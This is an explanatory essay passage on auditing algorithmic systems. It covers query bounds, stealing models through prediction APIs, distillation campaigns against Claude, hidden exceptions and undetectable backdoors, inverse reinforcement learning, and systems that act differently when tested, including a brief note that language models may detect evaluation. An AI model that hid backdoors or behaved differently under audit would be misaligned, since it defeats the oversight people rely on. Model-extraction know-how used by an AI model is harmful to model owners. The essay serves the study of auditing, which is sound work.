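The owner of a model can also help with the audit, even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study audits in which the owner claims a particular rate, such as "we approve 60% of applicants from group A". The auditor should accept the claim if it is wrong by at most ε_c and reject it if it is wrong by more than ε_f. In between, either verdict will do. The tolerance gap is

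g = ε_f − ε_c.

If the auditor accepts errors of up to 1 point and rejects errors above 5 points, g is 0.04.

An auditor working alone needs a number of queries on the order of 1/g². With the owner's help, the auditor needs only on the order of 1/g, while the owner does on the order of 1/g². The simplest version has four steps:

1. The auditor draws random applicants from group A and sends them to the owner.
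2. The owner runs the model on all of them and returns the decisions.
3. The auditor checks that the approval rate in those decisions is close to the claim.
4. The auditor secretly picks a few of the applicants, queries the model about them, and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the owner's.

This works because an owner who makes a badly wrong claim must falsify a noticeable share of the decisions to pass step 3, without knowing which ones the auditor will check. With g = 0.04 and Couteau and colleagues' margins, that share is at least 1%, unless the sample is unusually unrepresentative. The auditor then has less than a 5% chance of finding no false answers in 299 random checks, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Working alone, the auditor would need about 2,400 queries to estimate the rate to within 2 points. If g were ten times smaller, the auditor would need about 3,000 queries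 with this method and 240,000 alone.

The total work does not fall. In this example, the owner would have to evaluate about 18,400 applicants. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the two parties together need at least on the order of 1/g². The method also assumes that the owner cannot change the model once the audit has begun.

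To check a demographic parity gap this way, the auditor verifies four rates: the share of all applicants who belong to each group, and the share who belong to each group and get approved. This takes many more evaluations when a group is small. If a group contains 5% of applicants, a 1-point error in its approval rate corresponds to only 0.05 points of all applicants, so the tolerance gap must be 20 times smaller. The auditor then needs 20 times as many evaluations, and the owner needs 400 times as many. Sampling directly from the group avoids this increase.

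The saving matters most when each evaluation is expensive, for example when an expert has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The owner's experts and the auditor's may disagree even when both are honest. Couteau and colleagues' method can allow for this if the tolerance gap, g, is more than twice the average disagreement, so an average disagreement of 3 points would require a gap of more than 6.

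In an audit of a lender, however, finding representative applicants may be harder than querying the model. Couteau and colleagues prove that even with the owner's help, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples from the real population, except when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

A public program that generates artificial applicants would get round this, and the auditor would need only on the order of 1/g of them. If the owner fixed the model first and a lottery draw then determined the whole set of applicants, the owner could evaluate that set once for any number of auditors. But the result would apply only to the artificial population. If the probability of any event differs by at most 1 percentage point between the artificial and real populations, an overall approval rate can be wrong by at most 1 point. For a group that makes up 5% of the artificial population, Couteau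 and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 50 points.

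## How many queries it takes to reconstruct a policy or find a hidden exception

Measuring an approval rate precisely takes hundreds or thousands of queries, but an auditor can find a lender's credit-score cut-off with at most ten. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone at or above some whole-number score from 300 to 850, which leaves 551 possible cut-offs. The fastest method is bisection, always testing the middle of the remaining range.

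| Query | Score tested | Decision | Possible cut-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 575 | refused | 275 |
| 2 | 712 | approved | 137 |
| 3 | 643 | approved | 68 |
| 4 | 609 | refused | 34 |
| 5 | 626 | approved | 17 |
| 6 | 617 | refused | 9 |
| 7 | 621 | approved | 4 |
| 8 | 619 | refused | 2 |
| 9 | 620 | approved | 1 |

Finding some cut-offs takes a tenth query, but ten are always enough, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Doubling the number of possible cut-offs would add only one query. The choice of queries matters a lot, since testing ten random scores would leave about 100 possible cut-offs on average.

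Bisection works only if the rule is a single cut-off. If the auditor happened to use an address in the one postcode where the lender always refuses, every answer would be a refusal, and the auditor would conclude that the cut-off was 850.

### Solving for a formula

A formula with several inputs can leak almost as quickly if the system shows its raw score. Take a linear score with d inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β.

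A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant β. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. The simplest way is to set every input to zero to find β, then set each input to 1 in turn, while the others stay at zero, to find its weight.

If COMPAS's violent score were a weighted sum of 26 questionnaire answers and two ages, someone who could run the software and see the raw score could recover every weight with 29 queries. Tracing the curved effect of age would take perhaps a few dozen more.

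Many prediction services show a probability instead of a raw score. For a logistic regression this makes no difference, because the model calculates a linear score and converts it to a probability p, and log(p / (1 − p)) converts it back. Suppose a lender considers only years in the current job and missed payments, and shows each applicant's estimated chance of repaying:

| Years in job | Missed payments | Probability shown | log(p / (1 − p)) |
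|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 76.9% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 37.8% | −0.5 |

These three queries reveal the whole formula. The constant is 1.0, each year in the job adds 0.2, and each missed payment subtracts 1.5.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained logistic regressions on a range of datasets and then recovered each model from its answers to queries. Recovering a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's prediction service. The number of queries didn't depend on how much data the model was trained on.

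They also copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a smaller prediction service. To avoid stealing from anyone, they used models they had trained in their own accounts. The copies matched the originals on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
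| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The decision trees needed a different method because they have no equation to solve. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a person's income is above a threshold, and gives the same answer to everyone on the same branch. BigML also reported a confidence value with many digits, which often differed between branches and so could be used to identify them. The researchers found the thresholds by changing one input at a time and noting where the confidence value changed.

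The obvious defence is to hide the probabilities and return only the decision. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. An answer of only "approve" or "refuse" gives the auditor at most one bit of information, so the auditor has to locate the boundary between the two by something like repeated bisection.

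A copy is useful partly because the auditor can query it without limit. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that recognises 40 people's faces. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one person's face from the model's answers, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. The model had 412,160 unknown weights, so a good approximate copy took one query for every ten weights.

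### Copying a language model

The largest language models have far too many weights to solve for them all. In the 2016 tests, copying a small neural network very accurately took about five queries per weight. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion weights would take five trillion queries.

People who want to copy a language model therefore use distillation, which means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. They want the copy to perform similarly and don't need to recover the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also accuses Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It reports the following numbers of exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and a reply:

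| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million |

The Alibaba figure covers May to July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic had earlier said that Alibaba-linked operators took 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). The two figures may overlap.

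In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) estimated that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

Per-account limits did little to restrict these query budgets. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign used over 3,500 accounts to send nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

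Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those conversations gave the companies a sample of what people really ask, which an auditor who invents queries lacks.

#### How good are the copies?

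The counts measure how much these companies collected, but not how much they needed or how closely their models came to resemble Claude. The three agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged". A company may gain a lot from distilling a skill it has no good way to train on its own, and much less from distilling others.

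Uneven benefits seem more likely, because the campaigns Anthropic described in February concentrated on a few skills, such as coding and using software tools. Comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's answers would be more informative. Copies also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

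The companies also tried to learn more from each query. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that OpenAI withholds from users. Like the probabilities in the 2016 attacks, reasoning reveals more per query than the final answer alone.

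The defence is also similar. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The methods include restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A distilled copy can be good at the same tasks as the original without following the same policy. Anthropic thinks illicit copies of Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards, such as those that stop people from using it to develop biological weapons. This would be unsurprising if the distillers mostly asked about coding, because the copy learns from the situations the queries cover and may behave quite differently elsewhere.

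### Searching for a hidden exception

Even a copy that passes a demanding accuracy test can miss an exception. Tramèr and colleagues tested many of their copies on 10,000 random inputs. The rule "approve at 620 or above" differs from the lender's true rule on only about one in 95,000 possible applications, so it would have a 90% chance of matching the true rule on all 10,000 inputs.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a limit on how quickly anyone can find such exceptions. Suppose there are M candidate policies, all equally likely to be the true one. For every possible query there is a usual answer, and at most b of the candidates would give a different one. After n queries, the auditor's chance of naming the right policy is then at most

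(nb + 1) / M.

The proof is short:

1. A usual answer rules out only the candidates that would have given an unusual one, and there are at most b of these. As long as every answer is usual, n queries can therefore test at most nb candidates.
2. The true policy is one of the tested candidates with probability at most nb/M. Assume, generously, that the auditor always identifies it in that case.
3. Otherwise, at least M − nb candidates remain and nothing distinguishes them. The auditor can only guess, and is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb).
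4. The total chance of success is therefore at most nb/M + (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb), which equals (nb + 1)/M.

Choosing the queries at random doesn't help on average, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies, and none of those can beat the limit.

Suppose the auditor knows everything about the lender's rule except which of the 40,000 postcodes is the exception. The best approach is to submit an application with a score of 800 from one postcode after another. Each query tests one postcode, so b = 1, and a 90% chance of success takes 35,999 queries. If the exception were a single combination of score and postcode, the same chance would take about 19.8 million queries.

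A query that can test several candidates at once speeds up the search. Suppose the lender refused anyone who had ever lived in the odd postcode, and its form had space for ten past addresses. One application could then test ten postcodes, and the theorem's minimum would fall to 3,600 queries.

The theorem assumes that the auditor has no idea where to look, which is often too pessimistic. A lender that excludes an area usually has a reason. If the auditor could list 400 postcodes with a history of fraud and be 90% sure that the excluded one was among them, 400 queries would give a 90% chance of finding it. If a random software fault caused the exclusion, there might be no such clue.

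Shihab and colleagues also describe a simple artificial world in which the limit applies. An agent starts at a junction and enters one of M corridors at random. Each candidate policy behaves unusually in just one corridor, and all of them earn the same reward, so measuring the agent's performance can't distinguish them. With 1,024 corridors, an auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the policy. The researchers designed this example to isolate the problem and don't suggest that all policies are this hard to audit.

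#### When answers vary by chance

The search takes longer if the system's answers are partly random. Suppose the lender refuses 10% of well-qualified applicants in every postcode except one, where it refuses 50%. A single refusal proves little, so the auditor has to test each postcode several times.

For this case, Shihab and colleagues prove that even establishing whether there is an exception takes on the order of M/β queries. β measures how much the odd answers differ from the usual ones. If the usual refusal rate is p and the odd one is q, then

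β = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where the logarithms are natural. With refusal rates of 10% and 50%, β is about 0.37, and 40,000 postcodes give a figure of about 109,000 queries. If the odd postcode's refusal rate were only 20%, β would be about 0.037, and the figure would rise to 1.1 million. These are rough minimums, so an actual search could take many more.

The researchers also applied the formula to trained agents, including one that navigates a simulated maze. They changed how it moved at one of 160 places. By the formula, finding a small change would take at least on the order of 8,000 queries, and finding one five times as large would take at least 320. They estimated that a cautious practical search would need about 25 times as many queries in both cases.

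### What it means to find nothing

An auditor who samples at random and sees no exceptions can still put a limit on how common they are. If a share f of cases are exceptions, the chance of missing them all in n random queries is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If n random queries turn up no exceptions, the auditor can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of cases. This is called the rule of three. If exceptions made up 3/n of cases, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For example, 3,000 queries that find no exceptions suggest a frequency below one in 1,000. The size of the model doesn't affect this bound, just as it doesn't affect estimates of an approval rate.

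If the lender's applicants are spread evenly across postcodes, at most one in 40,000 falls under the exception, so the auditor would need at least 120,000 random applicants for a 95% chance of seeing it. Going through the postcodes one by one is faster because it never tests the same postcode twice, but the auditor must already suspect that the exception depends on postcode. With either method, the auditor must also know roughly where the cut-off is to recognise that a refusal at a score of 800 is unusual.

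Rare failures can still add up to many cases. If an auditor finds nothing wrong in a million random conversations with a chatbot, the upper bound from the rule of three is still about 3,000 bad conversations per billion.

The rule also applies only to the kind of situation the auditor sampled. An exception might depend on a phrase that ordinary users never type, but someone who knows the phrase could use it at any time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can hide exceptions in it that no feasible number of queries would find.

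### Why some large sets of policies are easy to search

An auditor can sometimes identify a policy with few queries even when many policies are possible. Shihab and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses a grid of N by N squares from one corner to the opposite one, moving only right or down. The auditor asks which way the agent goes from the first square, then from the square it reaches, and so on to the end. Every route has 2N − 2 steps, so this identifies the route in 2N − 2 queries.

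An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes, and the auditor needs 14 queries. If these were 3,432 corridors with one hidden exception, a 90% chance of identifying it would take 3,088 queries. The grid takes fewer because half the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer rules out half of them.

| What the auditor wants to find | Possibilities | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's cut-off | 551 | at most 10 |
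| A route across an 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 14 |
| A route across a 20 × 20 grid | about 35 billion | 38 |
| The lender's odd postcode | 40,000 | 35,999 for a 90% chance |

Following the route doesn't reveal what the agent would do on squares it never reaches. Shihab and colleagues treat two policies as equivalent if they act almost identically in the situations that normally arise. That is reasonable for describing ordinary behaviour, but an agent pushed off its usual route could still surprise the auditor.

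The number of queries needed to reconstruct a policy therefore depends more on how the possible policies differ than on how many there are or how large they are. Specifying one of the 35 billion routes takes 36 yes-or-no answers, while specifying one of the 40,000 postcodes takes only 16. The postcode is still much harder to find because the lender never answers questions such as "is the odd postcode in this half of the country?" Each application tests one postcode, and nearly every answer rules out only that one.

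## What can be learned by watching without asking

Someone who can't test suspicions about a lender by sending it applications may still be able to see its decisions on other people's. From these, the observer can learn to predict the next decision surprisingly well. If the lender's true policy is among those the observer considers, the total error in the predictions is limited, even over an unlimited number of decisions.

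### A limit on prediction errors

The observer gives each policy on the list a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. To predict the next action, the observer takes the weighted average of the probabilities the policies give it. After seeing the action, the observer updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the action, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

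Relative entropy measures how far a prediction is from the truth. If p(x) is the true probability of action x and q(x) is the predicted one, it is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and positive for any other. If a lender approves 60% of applicants at random and the observer predicts 50%, the relative entropy is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

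If the true policy has starting weight w, the expected total of these errors over all time is at most

ln(1/w).

The proof has four steps:

1. The observer's probability Q for a whole sequence of actions is a weighted average over the listed policies. One term in that average is w times the true probability P, so Q is at least wP.
2. Therefore ln(P/Q) is at most ln(1/w), whatever sequence occurs.
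3. The average of ln(P/Q) over the sequences that the true policy produces is the relative entropy for the whole sequence, so this is also at most ln(1/w).
4. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The relative entropy for the sequence therefore equals the expected total for the individual predictions. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, so it holds however long the observer watches.

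If the observer initially gives the true policy a one in a million chance of being right, the expected total error, measured as relative entropy, is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Pinsker's inequality implies that a prediction off by at least 10 percentage points adds at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to that total. The observer will therefore make predictions that far off in at most about 13.8/0.02 = 690 rounds on average.

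A deterministic policy is much easier to learn. Whenever the observer gives the actual action a probability of 50% or less, the error is at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so this can happen at most 19 times.

| Starting weight of the true policy | Limit on total error | Average rounds off by 10 points or more | Rounds at 50% or less, if the policy is deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | at most 345 | at most 9 |
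| One in a million | 13.8 | at most 690 | at most 19 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | at most 1,036 | at most 29 |

Ray Solomonoff proved an early version of this result in 1978, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. His observer considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. If the shortest program for the true rule is K bits long, the limit is roughly 0.69K, which is small for a simple lending rule but could be enormous for a large language model.

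#### Building a reputation

Economists use the same mathematics to study reputations. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) uses relative entropy to bound an observer's average prediction error. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) applies entropy methods to a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. According to *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), this simplified earlier proofs by Fudenberg and Levine, and by Sorin.

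In Mailath and Samuelson's main example, a firm serves a new customer each round and chooses high or low effort. Customers buy a customised product if they think high effort is more likely than not, and a standard product otherwise. Suppose they initially think there is a one in a million chance that the firm is a type that always makes a high effort. If the firm does so every time, and later customers can see this, at most 19 customers will buy the standard product.

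Learning is slower when customers see effort only indirectly. Suppose a product turns out well two-thirds of the time after high effort and one-third of the time after low effort. A customer who thinks high and low effort are equally likely then has a prediction error of only about 0.057. The limit of 13.8 therefore allows an average of up to 244 such customers instead of 19.

The customers learn what the firm will do, but not why. As long as it keeps making an effort, a firm that does so only because a good reputation is profitable looks the same as one that would do so anyway.

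### What the limit leaves out

The limit of 13.8 is an average over all the ways that chance could play out, so an unlucky observer could do worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

e × ln(6/δ) × (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

With a starting weight of one in a million and 95% confidence, this is about 228, or over 16 times the average limit.

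The limit also allows mistakes to come late. An observer could predict perfectly for ten years and then be badly wrong, if the true policy had behaved like a more heavily weighted one until then. The limit also counts every round equally, so a rare mistake about a war counts the same as one about a small loan.

More fundamentally, the true policy must be among those the observer considers. If the observer gives it zero weight, there is no limit. Suppose a lender approves half its applicants at random, but the observer considers only approval rates of 40% and 60%. Chance will sometimes favour one and sometimes the other. After a thousand decisions, the observer will usually be over 95% sure of one of them, and so off by about 10 points, an error that more decisions will not fix.

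We also can't conclude anything about situations that never arise, because the total includes only predictions for rounds that take place. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which customers first decide whether to buy. If nobody ever buys, a firm that would always make a high effort can't earn a reputation for it, because nobody sees what it would have done.

An observer can predict the lender's decisions well without knowing which postcode it excludes. Suppose the observer knows the rest of the rule and thinks each of the 40,000 postcodes is equally likely to be the excluded one. The limit is then ln(40,000), or about 10.6, even though an auditor may need tens of thousands of queries to find the postcode. The observer confidently predicts approval for every well-qualified applicant and is nearly always right. The large error comes when someone from the excluded postcode applies, which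 may never happen.

### Using a secret gives it away

So far, the policy has been chosen without regard to the observer. A player with private knowledge may have reason to consider who is watching, because acting on the knowledge can reveal it. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can profit by buying, but large orders may alert everyone else.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem, called repeated games with incomplete information. Sorin, in a review of their book of the same name, traces it to reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. In their basic model, two players play the same game repeatedly, but only one knows which game it is.

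Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives their simplest example of a secret that is worth hiding. A fair coin toss selects state a or state b, which then stays fixed, and only the informed player learns the result. Each round, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom while the opponent chooses Left or Right. Both then see the choices. The informed player wins the following amounts from the opponent:

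| Choices | Payoff in state a | Payoff in state b |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0 | 1 |

The obvious plan, playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, wins the informed player an average of ½ in the first round but lets the opponent infer the state. The opponent can then hold the informed player to zero in every later round by playing Right in state a and Left in state b.

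The informed player does better by ignoring the secret and tossing a coin each round to choose between Top and Bottom. Whatever the opponent does, this wins an average of ¼ per round. Over 1,000 rounds, that totals about 250, compared with about ½ for the obvious plan. A player who knows which round is the last can gain a little more by using the secret in that round, because the opponent can't respond afterward.

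Sometimes a secret isn't worth hiding. In another example, the informed player loses 1 when the players choose Bottom and Right in state a, or Top and Left in state b, and loses nothing otherwise. The informed player can avoid every loss by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, so there is no harm in the opponent learning the state. Ignoring the secret would mean losing an average of ¼ per round.

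#### Using only part of the secret

In a third game, the opponent has three choices:

| Informed player | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top in state a | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom in state a | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Top in state b | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom in state b | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and the payoff is zero. If the informed player ignores the state, the opponent plays Right, and the average payoff is also zero.

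The informed player's best plan is to use the secret only partly. In state a, the player picks Top with probability ¾ and Bottom with probability ¼, and in state b reverses these probabilities. The player then repeats that first choice forever. An opponent who sees Top will think state a 75% likely and will never learn more. Given that belief, the expected payoffs are 3 for Left, 1 for Middle and 1 for Right, so the informed player wins at least 1 per round on average. The same is true after Bottom, and the plan works even if the opponent knows it.

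Aumann and Maschler's theorem says how much a secret is worth in general. Let u(p) be the most that the informed player can guarantee per round by ignoring the secret when the opponent thinks state a has probability p. The informed player can move the opponent's belief to different values p₁, p₂ and so on, with probabilities λ₁, λ₂ and so on, but these values must average out at p. The long-run value of the game is the largest possible value of

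λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂) + … .

In the third game, u(½) is zero but u(¼) and u(¾) are both 1, so moving the opponent's belief to one of those values raises the payoff. In the first game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is highest at ½, so any movement away from ½ reduces the payoff.

A fixed secret can influence a player's actions for ever without the opponent becoming sure of it. If the secret changes over time, the player may have to reveal something repeatedly. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, found that the best plan then alternates between periods of hiding and periods of revealing.

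These results assume that one player's gain is the other's loss and that the opponent knows which games are possible. An outsider studying a secret algorithm often doesn't know what kind of secret to look for, which should make hiding easier.

### Do actions reveal goals?

An observer might hope to infer a policy's goal as well as predict its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies this problem. In reinforcement learning, a computer is given a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to recover the reward function.

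Many reward functions fit any given policy. The most trivial one gives zero reward for everything, which makes every policy equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero-reward function, but it only selects among the functions that fit and gives no evidence that the selected one is correct.

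Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions an observer can't tell apart, even with unlimited data. One kind of change, called potential shaping, gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. The additions cancel out along any route, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting point. For example, ignoring discounting, a delivery robot might gain 5 points for entering a park and lose 5 for leaving it. If its journeys start and end outside the park, it will choose the same routes as a robot that doesn't care about parks.

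Economists had found the same ambiguity earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on how people make a series of choices.

A second ambiguity comes from chance. Suppose a machine shows a green light one time in ten and a red light otherwise. One agent values green at 10 and red at 0, while another values both at 1. Using the machine is worth 1 on average to each agent, so both will prefer a sure reward of 2. If someone then adjusts the machine to show green half the time, using it becomes worth 5 to the first agent but still 1 to the second. Only the first agent will now choose the machine, and their earlier behaviour could not have revealed this difference.

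Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. The rewards that an observer inferred earlier may be completely wrong wherever the chances of different outcomes have since changed. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome, as they do here. Observing the same agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than one that doesn't. If an agent always chooses A over B, an observer learns only that A is better, not by how much. But if it chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, the observer can work out the difference. Choosing A 73% of the time means A is worth about 1 more than B, and 99% means about 4.6 more. This works only if the observer knows how the agent makes mistakes.

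#### Goals or mistakes?

That assumption is the target of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which is whatever process turns those goals into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy,

π = p(R).

Any policy is consistent with any goals, given some way of turning those goals into actions. A lender that refuses everyone in one postcode might want to exclude those people and be doing so competently. It might instead want only profit and be overestimating the risk of fraud there. It could even want to lose money and be pursuing that goal very badly.

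The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goals. Once a program describes the policy, it takes very little extra code to add one of these explanations:

- The agent has no goals and simply follows the policy.
- The agent's only goal is to do exactly what the policy does, and it succeeds.
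- The agent wants to avoid doing what the policy does, and always picks the worst action by its own standards.

A sensible explanation of human behaviour would probably take a longer program, because it has to specify many biases as well as the goals. Reversing both the goals and the planner also barely changes the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and always acts against it.

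The paper conjectures that sensible explanations are longer, and supports this with mostly informal arguments. Its main point doesn't depend on this, since the simplest explanations would include absurd ones even if the conjecture were false. The paper concludes that an observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable decision. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

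Assumptions that work for people may not work for an unfamiliar machine. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that behaviour may not be enough to identify a language model's goals if the model can detect when someone is evaluating it.

#### When the policy is enough

These problems matter less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, and so can predict every action. A trader who knows what orders a rival's software will place doesn't need to know whether the software works well or badly.

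Goals are useful when the observer knows only part of the policy or when circumstances change. They can also be easier to describe. "Deliver each parcel by the fastest route" is shorter than a list of turns for every possible journey, and it covers roads the observer has never seen the driver use. But as the green light example shows, goals that explain past behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions in new circumstances.

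### A formula for the Federal Reserve

One of the best-known policies that an outsider has inferred belongs to a committee of people. The US Federal Reserve sets a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed the formula

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2,

where r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the previous year and y is the percentage by which GDP is above or below its trend. If inflation is 2% and GDP is on trend, the rate is 4%. If inflation is 4% and GDP is 1% above trend, the rate is 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5%.

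Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, found that this formula matched the actual rate from 1987 to 1992 "remarkably well". His coefficients were round numbers that reflected research on which rules would work well, not estimates from the Fed's decisions. This makes the match more impressive, because a formula adjusted to fit past decisions will nearly always match them well. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) notes that a complicated enough rule can fit almost any past policy.

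Even so, six years contain only about two dozen quarters, and interest rates usually change gradually, so the period was not a demanding test. *The Taylor Rule* (Hetzel, 2000) also points out that almost any description of monetary policy will resemble Taylor's formula, since central banks generally raise rates when inflation is high and the economy is strong. Wickens, in a later paper also titled *The Taylor Rule*, agrees that the formula explains 1987 to 1992 well but concludes that the Fed did not follow it.

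In those years, the Fed departed most from the formula after the stock market crash of October 1987, when it cut rates to support the financial system. The formula has no term for a crash. Taylor accepted that policymakers would need more than a simple rule in such cases, and never suggested following his mechanically. Someone who inferred the formula from calm years would have had no warning of this exception.

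A much larger mismatch came in 2021. By the end of that year, US inflation was about 6%, which would imply an interest rate of 10% with GDP on trend, but the actual rate was close to zero.

Outsiders also can't tell from the formula what the Fed wanted, even for the years when it fitted. The GDP term could mean that the Fed cared about output and jobs for their own sake. But a central bank that cared only about inflation might also raise rates when GDP was high, if it expected a strong economy to push up prices. The two banks would set similar rates as long as inflation tended to follow strong growth. If that link broke, only the bank that cared about output and jobs would have a reason to keep responding to GDP.

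## When a system treats the auditor differently

The query counts so far rely on a system answering an auditor as it answers everyone else, but a system can behave differently when it detects an audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

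### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The evidence came from a small study that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned from West Virginia University. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. A state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official driving cycle on rollers. In later slides, the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), identifies the cars and puts the project's cost at about $69,000.

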